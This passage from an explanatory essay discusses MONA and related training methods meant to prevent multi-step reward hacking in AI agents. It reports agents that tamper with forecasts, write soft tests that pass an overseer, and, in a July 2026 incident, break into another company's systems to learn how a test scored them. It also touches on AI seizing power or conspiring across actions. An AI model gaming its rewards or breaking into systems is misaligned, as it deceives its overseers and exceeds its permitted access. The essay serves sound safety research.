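In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a sceptical reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it could produce capable agents, since it seemed a very scalable way to build an agent that operates a computer. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, was reluctant to speculate in public about companies' decisions. He did say that he could suggest improvements to any AI laboratory, even to its pursuit of capability, so the fact that companies don't use a method proves little about its merit. He added that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that in early 2025 there was little serious reward hacking to justify the loss, let alone hacking over several steps.

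The second reason is weaker now. METR, an independent evaluator, has since investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how a test was scoring them. Approval-based training may or may not have prevented this, but developers can no longer assume that the alternative carries little risk.

Companies keep most details of how they train their leading agents private. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a single reward at the end of an episode as standard practice for language models, and the OpenAI training run that Højmark and colleagues studied also rewarded outcomes. Byrnes nevertheless thought in 2025 that current training was partly like MONA, and that this was limiting the damage. Both descriptions can be true, because a reward at the end of an episode gives credit to every action within it and to nothing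 beyond it. If the episode is one reply to a user, the agent gains nothing by preparing for later conversations. But if it is a day of programming, thousands of actions share the credit, so training can reinforce a multi-step hack.

How much protection remains therefore depends on how long episodes become. Shah expected rewards to cover fairly short periods even in ordinary training, and wanted to use MONA anyway. Another commenter on Byrnes's post thought the period could grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable tasks depend on long memory and are hard to break into pieces. Byrnes thinks researchers might give up the remaining protection as they continue to trade safety for capability. Carlsmith sees the same pressure from customers, who will pay for AI trained to maximize their company's profit over a year.

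### Compromises

Developers don't have to choose between crediting one step and crediting the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate method in which the agent maximises

rᴵ(now) + γ·rᴵ(one step ahead) + … + γᴹ·rᴵ(M steps ahead) + rᴬ(the step after that)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward, rᴬ the overseer's approval, and M the number of further steps that count. Rewards within this window count almost in full, and rewards beyond it don't count at all. In the sales forecast example, setting M to 1 is enough to ruin the protection, because the agent can then see past setting up to the 100 for tampering. A hack with a longer preparation would usually stay out of reach. The method buys capability at a known price only if developers know how long the shortest dangerous hack is, which they generally don't.

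A developer persuaded by Ngo's objections might instead keep outcome-based training and add the overseer's approval to the reward. This loses very little capability and deters misconduct that the overseer can see. The MONA experiments include a test of this approach. The ordinary agents received the overseer's score for each step as well as the final reward, and still learned to hack. In the coding task, the score for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, but a heavier weight wouldn't have helped because the overseer gave repetitive and varied tests the same score.

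Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could keep ordinary training for most purposes and use MONA where they can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. A company might use ordinary training for an agent that drafts advertisements and MONA for one that runs its payroll. This would limit the loss of capability to a few systems. Developers would need to know in advance which failures they couldn't tolerate, but that is easier than knowing how an agent might cause them.

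Redwood Research proposes a way to avoid most of the performance loss. Developers would use separate approval for each action to train a model to pursue only the score of its current action. For real work, they would set the approval to nearly zero and tell the model so. Each action would then be scored by the final result of the whole task, and the model would work towards that result as effectively as one trained on outcomes. It might still be safer, because a model that pursues only the score of its current action would find it hard to seize power in one action or coordinate a conspiracy across many. Redwood is not much reassured by this, because the arguments that such a conspiracy would be difficult are fragile. The proposal also gives up the protection MONA was designed to provide, since scoring every action by the final result would again reward the model for writing soft tests.

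In a discussion of AI policy, Christiano said he preferred to make models smaller and train them on an overseer's evaluations of their actions. He thought this was about as risky as training a model to imitate people, and that it might produce a more capable model. A developer could then reach a given level of ability with less of the large-scale, opaque optimization that he considers the main danger. Another participant preferred to enlarge a model that imitates people rather than change what it was trained to do, and pointed out that a proposal discussed with a large group has already begun to affect the world. Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if training on evaluations made models more deceptive at the same level of ability. He also expected that developers would eventually want to use outcomes, in relatively safe ways.

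Under all of these compromises, the two companies still compete. In the post that accompanied the MONA paper, Farquhar hopes for an agreement between them. He wants AI systems that are good enough to build a very good future with as little risk as possible, and calls this a satisficing design, one that stops at good enough. He thinks a coalition might support such a design if people felt confident they could still have the things they want, but he describes this as a hope and a gamble.

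An agreement among companies would change their incentives more than any improvement to the overseer, because a handicap that every company shares gives none of them an advantage. The agreement would also have to hold up under targets like the one in the study by He and colleagues, where a single company under no outside threat let AI take over much of its reviewing within months. Members would also need a way to check on each other. Christiano thought a limit on model size would be much easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning, which would require close monitoring of every use of AI. A ban on outcome-based scores would also be hard to enforce, since a developer can break it by retraining an overseer on results, and the finished agent may look no different until it meets a task where the hack gives it an advantage.
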